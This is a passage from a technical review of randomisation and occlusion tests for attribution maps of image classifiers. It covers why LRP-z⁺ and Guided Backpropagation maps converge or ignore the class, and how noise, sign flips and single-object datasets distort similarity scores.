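For any two starting vectors with the same total, each layer multiplies their difference by 0.3. After five layers, the maps for two completely different classes differ by about 0.0024.

The map still depends on the weights near the image. Suppose we replace one of the five matrices with a matrix whose columns are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Replacing the matrix nearest the output changes the first entry of the map for (1, 0) from 0.572 to 0.568, whereas replacing the one nearest the image lowers it to 0.328. This would explain why Hedström and colleagues found that LRP-z⁺ responded clearly to bottom-up randomisation but hardly at all to top-down randomisation.

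The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with sizes modelled on VGG-16, treating each convolution as if its filter covered a single position. Chains of matrices without negative entries converged exponentially fast, reaching a single direction to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications.

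Real convolutions converge more slowly. Two neurons that look at separate windows of the image share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal, which violates a condition of the theorem. The pattern at each location can then become fixed while the upper layers still make one location brighter than another. Overlapping windows gradually extend the convergence to the whole image. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7, so a few successive 3 by 3 filters connect most of it.

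### Why DeepLIFT escapes

Negative entries can prevent convergence. A matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also passes on all the relevance, but it triples the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead of shrinking it. The basic LRP rule and gradient times input both allow negative entries, and neither converges.

DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations for an image with those for a reference image, was the only modified-backpropagation method in the study that did not converge. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets them influence each other. At a linear layer, a neuron's positive relevance combines positive relevance passed through positive weights with negative relevance passed through negative weights.

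To test whether this mixing was responsible, the researchers removed it. In the altered version, positive relevance could pass only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative weights. The maps converged, as the theorem predicts. Since the rest of the method was unchanged, this is good evidence that the mixing matters.

A small amount of negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. The αβ family of LRP rules adds α times the positive shares and subtracts β times the negative ones. The theorem doesn't cover these rules when β is above zero, but the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in practice. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, and the maps were noisier.

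### Random weights and random classes

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They used 200 validation images.

Under top-down randomisation of VGG-16, the converging methods' maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even when the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers, while the other methods' maps changed. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

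In the random-class test, which keeps the trained weights, the converging methods again had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the researchers computed the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, their difference had an L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences, of only 0.000371, so a user would see practically the same picture for either class.

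This fault is easy to miss on standard datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, because their images usually show one object and a map that ignores the class will still highlight it. The researchers concede that the fault may not matter in every application. They give the example of using LRP to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the disease affects the whole brain and local, low-level features are enough to predict it.

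### Cosine similarity convergence

An SSIM near 1 has several possible causes, including faint patches and smooth maps. *When Explanations Lie* therefore introduced a measure, cosine similarity convergence, that needs no image score and no randomised weights. It checks directly whether relevance from a later layer can still affect the result further down:

1. Take the trained network and an image, and choose a layer $k$.
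2. Replace the relevance at layer $k$ with a vector $v_1$ of normally distributed random numbers, and send it down towards the image by the method's own rule.
3. Do the same with a second random vector, $v_2$.
4. At each lower layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two results, $\frac{r_1\cdot r_2}{\|r_1\|\,\|r_2\|}$.

Cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the matrices between the two layers have converged to rank one, both results lie along the same vector $c$, so their similarity is 1 or −1. In the two-by-two example, the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, which rises to 0.84 after one layer, 0.98 after two and 0.99999 after five.

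The researchers used five random vectors for each image. The methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except for the basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT and the αβ rule with large values on VGG-16. On the small CIFAR-10 network, six layers were enough to bring the median similarity for the z⁺ rule within a millionth of 1.

In convolutional layers, the measure compares the two results separately at each location. It can therefore show that the pattern at a location is fixed, but not whether the later layers can still change the relative brightness of two locations. The last step, from the first layer to the image, is less informative than the others because a pixel has only three colour channels. Vectors with so few entries have fewer ways to differ, so the similarity jumps at this step.

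A similarity score near 1 is strong evidence that the method has lost the information from the later layers. A low score shows only that the method kept some of that information, not whether the map describes it well.

### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

The rank-one theorem does not apply to Guided Backpropagation because the method sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so it is not a chain of fixed matrices. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offered another explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, arguing that the method partly reconstructs the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

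Their proof starts from a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, all with normally distributed random weights. For any small patch of the image, only the filters that respond positively to it are active, and these all point to the same side as the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters whose connections to the output are positive and drops the rest. If there are enough filters, the remaining ones are spread evenly around the patch, so their sum points in the same direction as the patch. Combining the results for all the patches gives an approximation of the image.

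In two dimensions, suppose a patch is (0.9, 0.4) and the layer has many filters in each of eight evenly spaced directions. Four directions respond positively: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Dropping the negative connections leaves each of these contributing about equally, so their sum is proportional to (2.41, 1.00). Scaled so that its first entry is 0.9, the sum is (0.9, 0.37), which is close to the patch. The plain gradient also keeps the negative connections, so positive and negative terms largely cancel in every direction, leaving noise.

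The reconstruction works because convolutional filters are small. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimated that at most about a thousand such filters would bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer covers about 150,000 input values at once. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden neurons produced noise. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller picture, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

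Training makes the recovery partial because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out. When the researchers loaded trained weights into VGG-16 starting from the earliest layers and left the later layers random, each additional convolutional stage removed more of the background. Also loading the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference.

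They also made maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, with both trained and random weights. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

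The theory is weaker for trained networks than for random ones, so the case for trained networks depends mainly on the experiments. To explain why the class makes so little difference in VGG-16, the researchers compared the weights of two neurons in its first fully connected layer and found similar histograms. But two neurons can have the same histogram even if their large weights are on different inputs.

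In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended the image-recovery result to the z⁺ rule and Rectified Gradients. They showed that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as every direction is equally likely. On VGG-16, random weights drawn evenly from a ring gave maps about as close to the input as normally distributed weights did. The maps were clearly less close when each weight was drawn separately from the range −1 to 1, which favours some directions.

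### The bug in the 2018 code

Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change however much of the network they randomised. This was partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps for Guided Backpropagation and confirmed that a bug in the 2018 implementation had kept both methods' maps identical for early layers. Adebayo and colleagues updated the experiments when they revised their paper in November 2020 and said that their results and conclusions had not changed.

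The claim about later layers has held up. In the new experiments, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed identical when only the last layer of VGG-16 was random, and Nie and colleagues had reached a similar result with their own code. But their results contradict the claim that the method doesn't depend on the model at all. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, the map became blurry. When they randomised only a layer in the fifth convolutional stage, the map stayed clean and free of background.

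The most striking illustrations from 2018 should therefore be read with care. The original paper shows Guided Backpropagation maps of an X-ray for a trained Inception v4 and for one with completely random weights, and calls them "virtually indistinguishable". This comparison covers every layer, including the early ones that the bug affected.

### Separating the two explanations

Binder and colleagues argue that much of the similarity after top-down randomisation is legitimate, because large activations survive in the layers that keep their trained weights. But the same map can also stay similar because the method ignores the upper layers. In a z⁺ map of a fish in a lake, the water may correctly be dark because the lower layers barely respond to it, while the outline of the fish may wrongly stay the same because nothing from the upper layers reaches it. The similarity score would be high in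 either case.

The LRP maps that Binder and colleagues used to illustrate their argument can't show whether LRP ignores the later layers. They applied a rule in VGG-16's convolutional layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions, most strongly near the image, so partial convergence is possible there too. Their comparison with a map computed from layer 12 doesn't rule this out, because any starting point at that layer would give a similar map if relevance converges to a single direction on its way down to the image.

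Explaining a random class is more informative, because the network and its activations are the same for every method. Some similarity between the two maps is legitimate, since both classes depend on the same lower layers. But those layers can't explain why one method scores nearly 1 and another 0.6 on the same images, so the difference must come from the methods. Noise could account for some of it by lowering the scores of the gradient-based methods, so a photograph with two different objects, such as a dog and a cat, makes a clearer test. A method that produces the same map for both has failed, however large the activations are.

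Tests with random relevance vectors separate the explanations even better. The basic LRP rule multiplies by activations at every layer, so surviving activations should affect it as much as any method. But two random vectors did not converge under this rule, although they did under the z⁺ rule. Large activations are therefore not enough to make a method ignore the relevance passed back from later layers.

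Zheng and colleagues tested the role of large activations. In a trained VGG-16, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of the positive ones. For Guided Backpropagation, Rectified Gradients and the z⁺ rule, the choice made a clear difference when they started from a layer near the image. When they started from higher layers, the difference shrank to zero, so these methods give much the same map even without the large activations. The experiment left out methods such as gradient times input, so it does not refute Binder and colleagues' argument about those methods.

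The same paper challenges the rank-one account. Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs in the fully connected layers, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that if the maps were the result of rank-one convergence, changing the top layers would have no effect. That is true of a fully converged chain, but convolutions converge locally first, and removing nearly all the inputs may leave whole regions of the image without any relevance to pass down. The experiment shows that the later layers can still remove parts of the map, but not that they can change its details.

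A map can ignore the class and still do well in an occlusion test, as Guided Backpropagation did. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the pixels with high scores feed many active neurons, so hiding them disrupts the output whichever class the map was meant to explain. On photographs with one object, this disruption is often enough for the map to do better in the test than one from a noisier method that does respond to the class.

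### Composite LRP rules

Many users of LRP apply different rules to different layers. A common composite uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers, where convergence would be fastest, and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested this composite with α = 1 and α = 2.

On VGG-16, randomising the weights did change the composite maps, which improved the similarity score, but it mostly changed the brightness of whole areas. Random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align as soon as the αβ rule was applied. The later layers could make some areas of the map brighter and others darker, but could not change which details it highlighted within an area.

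A small example shows how a similarity score can miss this. Suppose the convolutional layers fix the pattern within each of two areas at (0.57, 0.43), and the upper layers weight the areas by 3 and 1. The map is then (1.71, 1.29, 0.57, 0.43). If randomisation swaps the weights, the map becomes (0.57, 0.43, 1.71, 1.29), and the rank correlation is −0.6. The method would easily pass the randomisation test, although the pattern within each area hasn't changed.

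On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step below it sends the same gradient to every location. The αβ rule can then converge over dozens of convolutional layers.

Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result more sensitive to the class, but both maps still come from the converging rule. The difference between them is tiny, like the difference between the cat and spaniel maps, and scaling it for display or comparison makes its values look as large as those of any other map.

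## How noise and sign flips produce a low score

A false pass can happen because the maps are noisy, or because randomisation reversed their sign without changing their pattern.

### Why independent noise gets the lowest score

Binder and colleagues proved that noise does well in the test when SSIM is the measure. Their Theorem 1 applies to two patches, $A$ and $B$, from the same place in two maps, with fixed means and variances and a covariance that is zero or positive. Under these conditions, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero.

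The proof takes a few lines. SSIM is the product of a mean factor, which doesn't contain the covariance, and the covariance factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The denominator is fixed and the numerator grows with $\sigma_{AB}$, so this factor is smallest at $\sigma_{AB}=0$. The mean factor always lies between −1 and 1, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ never exceeds $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. At zero covariance, the absolute value of the score is therefore at most

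$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Two independent maps have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that fills its maps with random numbers reaches this minimum. The minimum is about 0.04 for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The theorem compares only patches of the same contrast. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same bound is 0.95, so faint noise fails the test when scored by SSIM and only strong noise passes. The theorem also does not cover negative covariances, which can lower the score to zero or below. Binder and colleagues point out that this exception matters little in practice, because independent noise still scores very close to zero.

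Other measures have the same weakness. The numerator of the rank correlation is the covariance of the two lists of ranks. If that covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible correlation is 0, and independent noise reaches it on average. Contrast plays no part here, so even faint noise passes. (Binder and colleagues add that the ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do. That isn't true in general: the maps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) have a large positive covariance and a rank correlation of −0.14. The theorem about ranks doesn't need the claim.)

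For mean squared error the direction is reversed, and a large error means a pass. Suppose the tester scales both maps to an average squared score of 1. Writing $A'$ and $B'$ for the scaled maps, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ for their means and covariance, the expected error is

$$E[(A'-B')^2]=2-2\sigma'_{AB}-2\mu'_A\mu'_B$$

With non-negative covariance, the error is largest when the covariance is zero. If the means are also zero, it is exactly 2.

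In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the errors for the gradient and integrated gradients were close to 2. They call this "conspicuous" because two uncorrelated maps with zero means would give the same error, and noisy gradients would produce such maps. The result fits their explanation but can't confirm it, because a method with no noise would also have an error of 2 if its new map had nothing in common with its old one. The value of 2 applies only to signed maps. If a tester takes absolute values first, two maps of unrelated normal noise have an error of about 0.73, because their means are no longer zero.

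### Gradient noise

The theorems about random attributions matter in practice only if real attribution methods behave like noise. Gradients of deep ReLU networks do to some extent. The gradient at a pixel is the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to the output, of the product of the weights along each path. Positive and negative products largely cancel. Neighbouring pixels use different filter weights, so the remainder can vary almost at random from one pixel to the next. This is called gradient noise, or shattered gradients. Binder and colleagues expect it to carry over to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which average many gradients.

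Gradient noise is deterministic, so a low score still proves that the weights affected the map. But the score can't show how much of the change was in the informative part of the map.

In a simple model, each map is a pattern plus unrelated noise, and noise makes up a share $r$ of the variance in both maps. If the two patterns have a correlation of $c$, the maps have a correlation of $(1-r)c$. The next table applies this formula to two hypothetical methods.

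| Method | Correlation of the patterns | Share of noise | Correlation of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

The noisy method gets the better result even though randomisation barely changed its pattern and greatly changed the clean method's. Binder and colleagues conclude that one can't separate the effect of randomisation from the amount of noise in a method's maps, so it is a mistake to rank methods by their scores.

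Noise in just one of the two maps is enough to produce a low score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that randomising the weights makes the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, and that the effect depends on how the weights are randomised. If the trained network's map is clean and noise makes up 90 per cent of the variance in the other, the two maps have a correlation of only 0.32 even when their underlying patterns are identical. The tester would see a clear picture turn into a speckled one and would probably conclude that the method had passed. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports a similar outcome for its own method, whose maps looked "less visually coherent" after the last layer of ResNet-18 was randomised. One would hope for less coherent maps from a network with a meaningless output, but added noise can also make maps look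 less coherent.

The problem gets worse when researchers use the test to tune a method. In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warn that choosing a method's settings by its randomisation score might select noisier explanations. With SmoothGrad, for example, the user chooses how many noisy copies of the input to use. Fewer copies leave more noise in the explanation, so choosing the number that gives the lowest similarity would tend to undo the smoothing.

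### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test disagreed. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three trained networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the randomisation test, they reset the layers from the top down, scaled the maps by their second moment and computed SSIM.

The occlusion test left the networks alone and altered the photographs:

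1. Make a blurred copy of the photograph.
2. Divide the attribution map into square regions and find the 30 with the highest average score.
3. Starting with the highest, replace each region of the photograph with the same region of the blurred copy.
4. After each replacement, record the probability that the network gives to the class.

A lower curve is better because it means the probability falls sooner. The researchers ran the test with regions of 8 by 8 and 15 by 15 pixels. Even with the larger regions, the test blurs at most 13 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

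The randomisation and occlusion tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP kept a higher SSIM under randomisation than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and so did worse on that test. They did substantially better than those three methods under occlusion.

Noise would push the results in these directions because it lowers the similarity between two maps, which helps a method in the randomisation test, and scrambles the order of the regions, which hurts it under occlusion. Averaging the scores within each region should have limited the scrambling, since the average of 225 independent noise values is typically 15 times smaller than a single value. The gradient methods still did worse under occlusion, which suggests that noise isn't the only reason. The plain gradient, for instance, describes how the output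 responds to a tiny change in a pixel, whereas occlusion blurs a whole region. The conflicting results also don't show that Guided Backpropagation is reliable, since a map that ignores the class can still do well under occlusion.

Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is "not a perfect criterion". It makes a photograph partly implausible, and the result depends on which of many ways the tester chooses to hide the regions. They chose blurring because it removes texture but keeps the colours, which makes the altered image less unnatural than one with random patches. They argue that occlusion at least examines the trained model that people will use, whereas randomisation examines a model that nobody would use, and they doubt that the randomisation result relates to any practical question about the trained model.

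Other measurements show that the weakness of occlusion tests can be serious. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* compares methods on ResNet-18 with two tests. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first (lower is better), and the insertion test adds them to a blurred image (higher is better).

| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.51 |
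| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Random mask | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| The paper's own method, without smoothing | 0.21 | 0.85 |

The paper's method is the worst of the four at deletion, behind a random mask, and the best at insertion. The researchers call the deletion score uninformative in most cases, because most methods do no better than the random mask. They have an interest in saying so, since their own method did badly at deletion, but it is hard to explain why the same method would rank last on one test and first on the other if both measure faithfulness well.

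*Hidden Monotonicity* contains a similar warning. One of its tests on VGG-16 replaces pixels with the image's mean colour, 112 at a time, and measures how much the class score drops over the first 20 per cent of pixels. Replacing pixels in random order scored 1.59, while the maps of Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, scored 1.25, and a larger value is better. Scattered dots probably disturb a convolutional network more than a single blank area does, so noise can raise a map's score in this test too. Binder and colleagues' use of square regions avoids much of this problem, but a damaged image can still lower the output for the wrong reason.

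The conflict between the tests shows that at least one of them is a poor guide to the quality of a map, but not which one. To measure how much noise contributed to the differences in SSIM, one has to remove the noise and run the randomisation test again.

### Repeating the test with less noise

Hedström and colleagues did this in 2024. They added random noise to the photograph $N$ times, computed a map for each noisy copy and averaged the maps. They did the same for the randomised network, using the same method, and then compared the two averages:

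$$\mathrm{SSIM}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{E}(x+g_i)\right)$$

Here $E$ is the map from the trained network, $\hat{E}$ is the map from the randomised one, and $g_i$ is the noise added to the photograph. The procedure applies SmoothGrad's averaging step to every method, which should cancel whatever part of a map changes from copy to copy. With $N=1$ it is close to the ordinary test. The group tried values of $N$ up to 300, and the results changed little beyond 50.

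They tested seven attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With 50 copies, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so these methods did worse than before. SSIM barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺. One would expect this if noise had been lowering the gradient-based methods' scores.

But the differences between methods did not go away. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods at any stage of the randomisation shrank only slightly:

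| Network | Largest gap, one copy | Largest gap, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 0.38 | about 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | about 0.50 | about 0.46 |

Noise that the averaging could remove therefore accounts for about a tenth of the largest gap. Under the simple model above, averaging would nearly have closed the gap if noise had been the main cause. Suppose noise makes up 90 per cent of a map's variance and is independent in each copy. Averaging 50 copies cuts the noise to about 15 per cent of the variance and raises the correlation between two maps with the same pattern from 0.10 to 0.85.

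"A tenth" is a rough figure for several reasons. The noisy copies are all close to the same photograph, so their gradient noise may be partly shared, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. The largest gap also involves only two methods at one stage, and they need not be the same two before and after, so the gap between the gradient and Guided Backpropagation may have narrowed by more than 0.04. The group randomised the networks from the bottom up, while Binder and colleagues worked from the top down, where the differences between methods are larger to begin with. It is still unknown how much of those larger differences comes from noise.

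Noise removal may not account for all of the rise in SSIM for the gradient-based methods. Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for two of them, the unsigned gradient and SmoothGrad. Signed noise averages out to zero, but its absolute values average out to its typical size. If the gradient is noisier along the edges of a bird than in the sky, averaging many unsigned maps will produce a clean outline of the bird, for the trained network and probably for the random one too. It is unclear from their description of the experiment whether they took absolute values before or after averaging. If they did so before, some of the new similarity comes from where the noise is strong rather than from a pattern that the noise had been hiding.

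The experiment still indicates fairly clearly that noise gives gradient-based methods a real advantage in the test, but that most of the largest gap in these two networks has other causes, such as how smooth the maps are or how much a method takes from the later layers. Theorem 1 proves that noise can produce a perfect score, not that it produced the scores in any particular experiment.

Hedström and colleagues also question whether a tester should remove the noise at all. Someone who uses the plain gradient sees the noisy map, which a score for the smoothed map may not represent. The procedure needs at least 50 maps where the ordinary test needs one, and the right amount of added noise depends on the data. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy copies, so the procedure makes the method harder to distinguish from the test. With or without the averaging, all the methods changed to some degree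 under randomisation, so they all passed a yes-or-no test of dependence on the weights.

### When the whole map changes sign

Maps with very little noise can also get a low score, because randomising the last layer sometimes reverses a map's sign. *When Explanations Lie* corrected this for two methods, the z⁺ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. The paper also shows an example from PatternAttribution, a related method that estimates which part of each layer's input is signal. When the researchers randomised the last layer of VGG-16, red and blue swapped in the map.

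The flip happens because these methods converge to a fixed pattern $c$, so the last layer can change only the number that multiplies it. With the z⁺ rule, every backward step multiplies by non-negative shares, so this number has the same sign as the class score at the output. A trained network usually gives the correct class a score well above zero. When the last layer's weights are drawn at random around zero, the new score is about as likely to be negative as positive.

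For example, an attribution method might always divide the class score between two pixels in the proportions 0.57 and 0.43. A score of 15 gives the map (8.6, 6.5). If randomising the last layer changes the score to −0.5, the map becomes (−0.29, −0.22). Dividing each map by its largest absolute value gives (1, 0.75) and (−1, −0.75). The rank correlation is −1 because the sign flip reverses the order of the pixels, even though the last layer does not affect how they share the relevance.

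Averaging over photographs can hide sign flips. If the map's sign flips for half of the photographs and the map stays the same for the other half, the rank correlations are −1 and 1, and their average is 0. Two unrelated maps would also score 0, so the method would pass with the best possible score. The individual scores would reveal the problem because they would cluster at −1 and 1 instead of around 0.

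SSIM reacts to a flip less predictably. The high-contrast patch in the earlier example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, scores −0.96 against its own negative. A smoother patch with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.64, because the constant $C_2$ keeps the covariance factor positive. A flipped map could therefore get a high or a low average score, depending on how much fine detail it contains.

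This is why the researchers kept the larger of the SSIM values for the new map and its negative. In the example with two pixels, the same correction would raise the rank correlation from −1 to 1. The method would then fail the test, which is the right result if the test is meant to check whether the last layer affects which pixels the map highlights.

The correction slightly inflates scores, even when the maps are unrelated, because it keeps the larger of two values. For two coarse maps of 7 by 7 independent values, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.14 in either direction, and keeping the larger value gives an average of about 0.12 instead of 0. The effect is negligible for detailed maps with thousands of independent values.

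A more serious objection is that the flip can be correct. LRP divides the class score among the pixels, so if the score becomes negative, the contributions should add up to a negative number. The corrected score is designed to exclude this sign change and measure only whether the pattern changed. To test whether the map distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it, a tester has to report the uncorrected score as well.

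### The SplitLRP result

The number multiplying the pattern can change in size as well as sign, and a change in size may explain a puzzling result in *Hidden Monotonicity*, a paper that appeared in January 2026 and later at CVPR. The paper splits a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights, whose difference is the original network. Its method, SplitLRP, applies LRP to this pair.

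In their three-layer test on VGG-16, the researchers compared the maps with HOG similarity, signed rank correlation and SSIM. The arrows in the paper's table of results point upwards, as if high values were good, but its text uses the usual reading, in which low similarity means stronger dependence on the weights. These are some of the averages:

| Method | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
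| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, layer 19 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |

SplitLRP's maps hardly changed by HOG similarity and rank correlation, so the method clearly fails the randomisation test on those measures. Its SSIM scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.56 across its four versions, which indicates a larger change than for gradient times input. The measures conflict in the same way for Deconvolution, a modified-backpropagation method related to Guided Backpropagation.

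The high values are plausible. With only non-negative weights, LRP on the split network works much like the z⁺ rule, so the later layers should lose their influence on the pattern. The researchers instead attribute the values to the very large gradients that build up in a network without negative weights, which make changes in the last layers insignificant by comparison. Under either explanation, the pattern should survive randomisation, and the researchers conclude that SplitLRP is "fairly insensitive" to it.

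The explanation for the low SSIM depends on how the researchers processed the maps. The appendix of the January version describes the three measures but mentions no rescaling before SSIM. SplitLRP's scores add up to the output of one of the two networks, and giving the last three layers new random weights can change that output a great deal. The maps before and after could therefore have the same pattern but differ in the size of their values.

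Neither the ranks nor the correlation of edge histograms would register such a change, but SSIM would. If one map is $k$ times the other and the constants are negligible, each factor of SSIM equals $2k/(1+k^2)$, so

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\left(\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

For $k=2.4$ the score is about 0.5. If the patches average to zero, the mean factor is 1 and $k$ must be about 3.7 for the same score. Multiplying every pixel value by the same factor of two to four would therefore be enough to produce the reported values, without changing how the pixels rank.

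This explanation is likely but not established. An average SSIM near 0.5 could also come from averaging blank patches, which score 1, with bright patches that differ greatly in magnitude and score close to 0. Both explanations depend on the magnitude of the maps, so scaling each pair to the same average squared score and recomputing SSIM would show whether a difference in magnitude caused the low score. If the new SSIM is close to 1, the original low score was a false pass. If it stays near 0.5, the maps changed in a way that the other two measures did not detect.

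## How the choice of images and task affects the verdict

A trained network and a random one can also get similar maps because the test image contains only one thing worth highlighting. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this is a risk with the standard datasets, so a method may fail the randomisation test because of the images and not because it ignores the weights. Their argument has five steps:

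1. If a method's maps don't depend on the network, they are useless for finding faults in it.
2. An MNIST image contains a single digit, which decides the label. An ImageNet photograph usually contains a single centred object that does the same.
3. A correct map for the trained network therefore highlights this object.
4. A random network may also represent the image well enough for its map to highlight the object.
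5. The two maps can then be alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld accept the first step, on which the test is based. They dispute only that similar maps on such images show that a method is independent of the network.

The fourth step has some support, since Cao and Wu found that the large activations of a random ResNet-50 tend to lie on the object. The third step is harder to accept as stated, because a map that explains why a network classifies a digit as a 3 and not an 8 might have to highlight the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have ink. Two maps can also cover the same digit but differ in which strokes they mark as most important. The argument can therefore explain why both maps highlight the same region, but not why they would agree pixel by pixel.

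In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues had used the same observation for the opposite purpose, to explain why users don't notice when a map ignores the class. Single-object images can both make a sound method fail the randomisation test and make an unsound map look right.

### The causal graph

Yona and Greenfeld restate the problem as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the model (trained or random) and the map. They define a task as a distribution of images and their labels. The task affects the trained model, which learned from it, and the test images, which come from the same source. The map depends on the image and the model. The model and the map are therefore linked by a second route, which runs from the model back to the task and then through the image to the map. Statisticians call this a back-door path, and it can distort an estimate of how the model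 affects the map.

Their remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and average the differences:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. If digit recognition is the only task, the sum has a single term and the formula describes the 2018 test. With more tasks, a near-zero difference on one of them is not enough to reject the method.

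Calling this problem "confounding" is arguably too strong. The tester chooses the weights and gives both networks the same image, which already closes the back-door path. A tester who finds no difference on MNIST has measured the effect correctly for MNIST, and is wrong only to assume that the result holds for every other task. Either way, the practical advice is to include tasks for which the correct map of the trained network should differ from the map of a random one.

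### Half digits, added shapes and paired photographs

Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks and tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation on them, always comparing trained networks with fully random ones.

For the first task, the researchers deleted the lower half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones, which it did perfectly. Guided Backpropagation maps of whole digits then differed clearly between the trained and random networks. For normal digit recognition, the researchers took the near-zero difference from the 2018 paper and did not report a new measurement. Because of the bug in that paper's original code, the contrast between the two tasks may be smaller than it seems.

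In the next experiment, each digit had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with an accuracy of 0.99. The first network's maps highlighted the shape and the second's highlighted the digit, and neither looked like the random network's map.

The last task used TinyImageNet, which contains ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each test image combined a picture from one group of five classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream, gondola) with a distractor from another group (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone, baboon), in random positions. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to ignore the distractor. A pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned on these pairs, reached a test accuracy of about 0.77, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among the five labels. For an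 espresso next to a distractor, the fine-tuned network's attribution maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random ResNet-18 and of the pretrained network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example maps. They report no similarity scores and did not randomise the networks layer by layer. Judging by eye is less of a problem here than usual, because it is easy to see whether a map highlights one picture or two. They conclude that the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, and that the test may therefore be too weak for choosing between them.

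### Which layers changed the maps?

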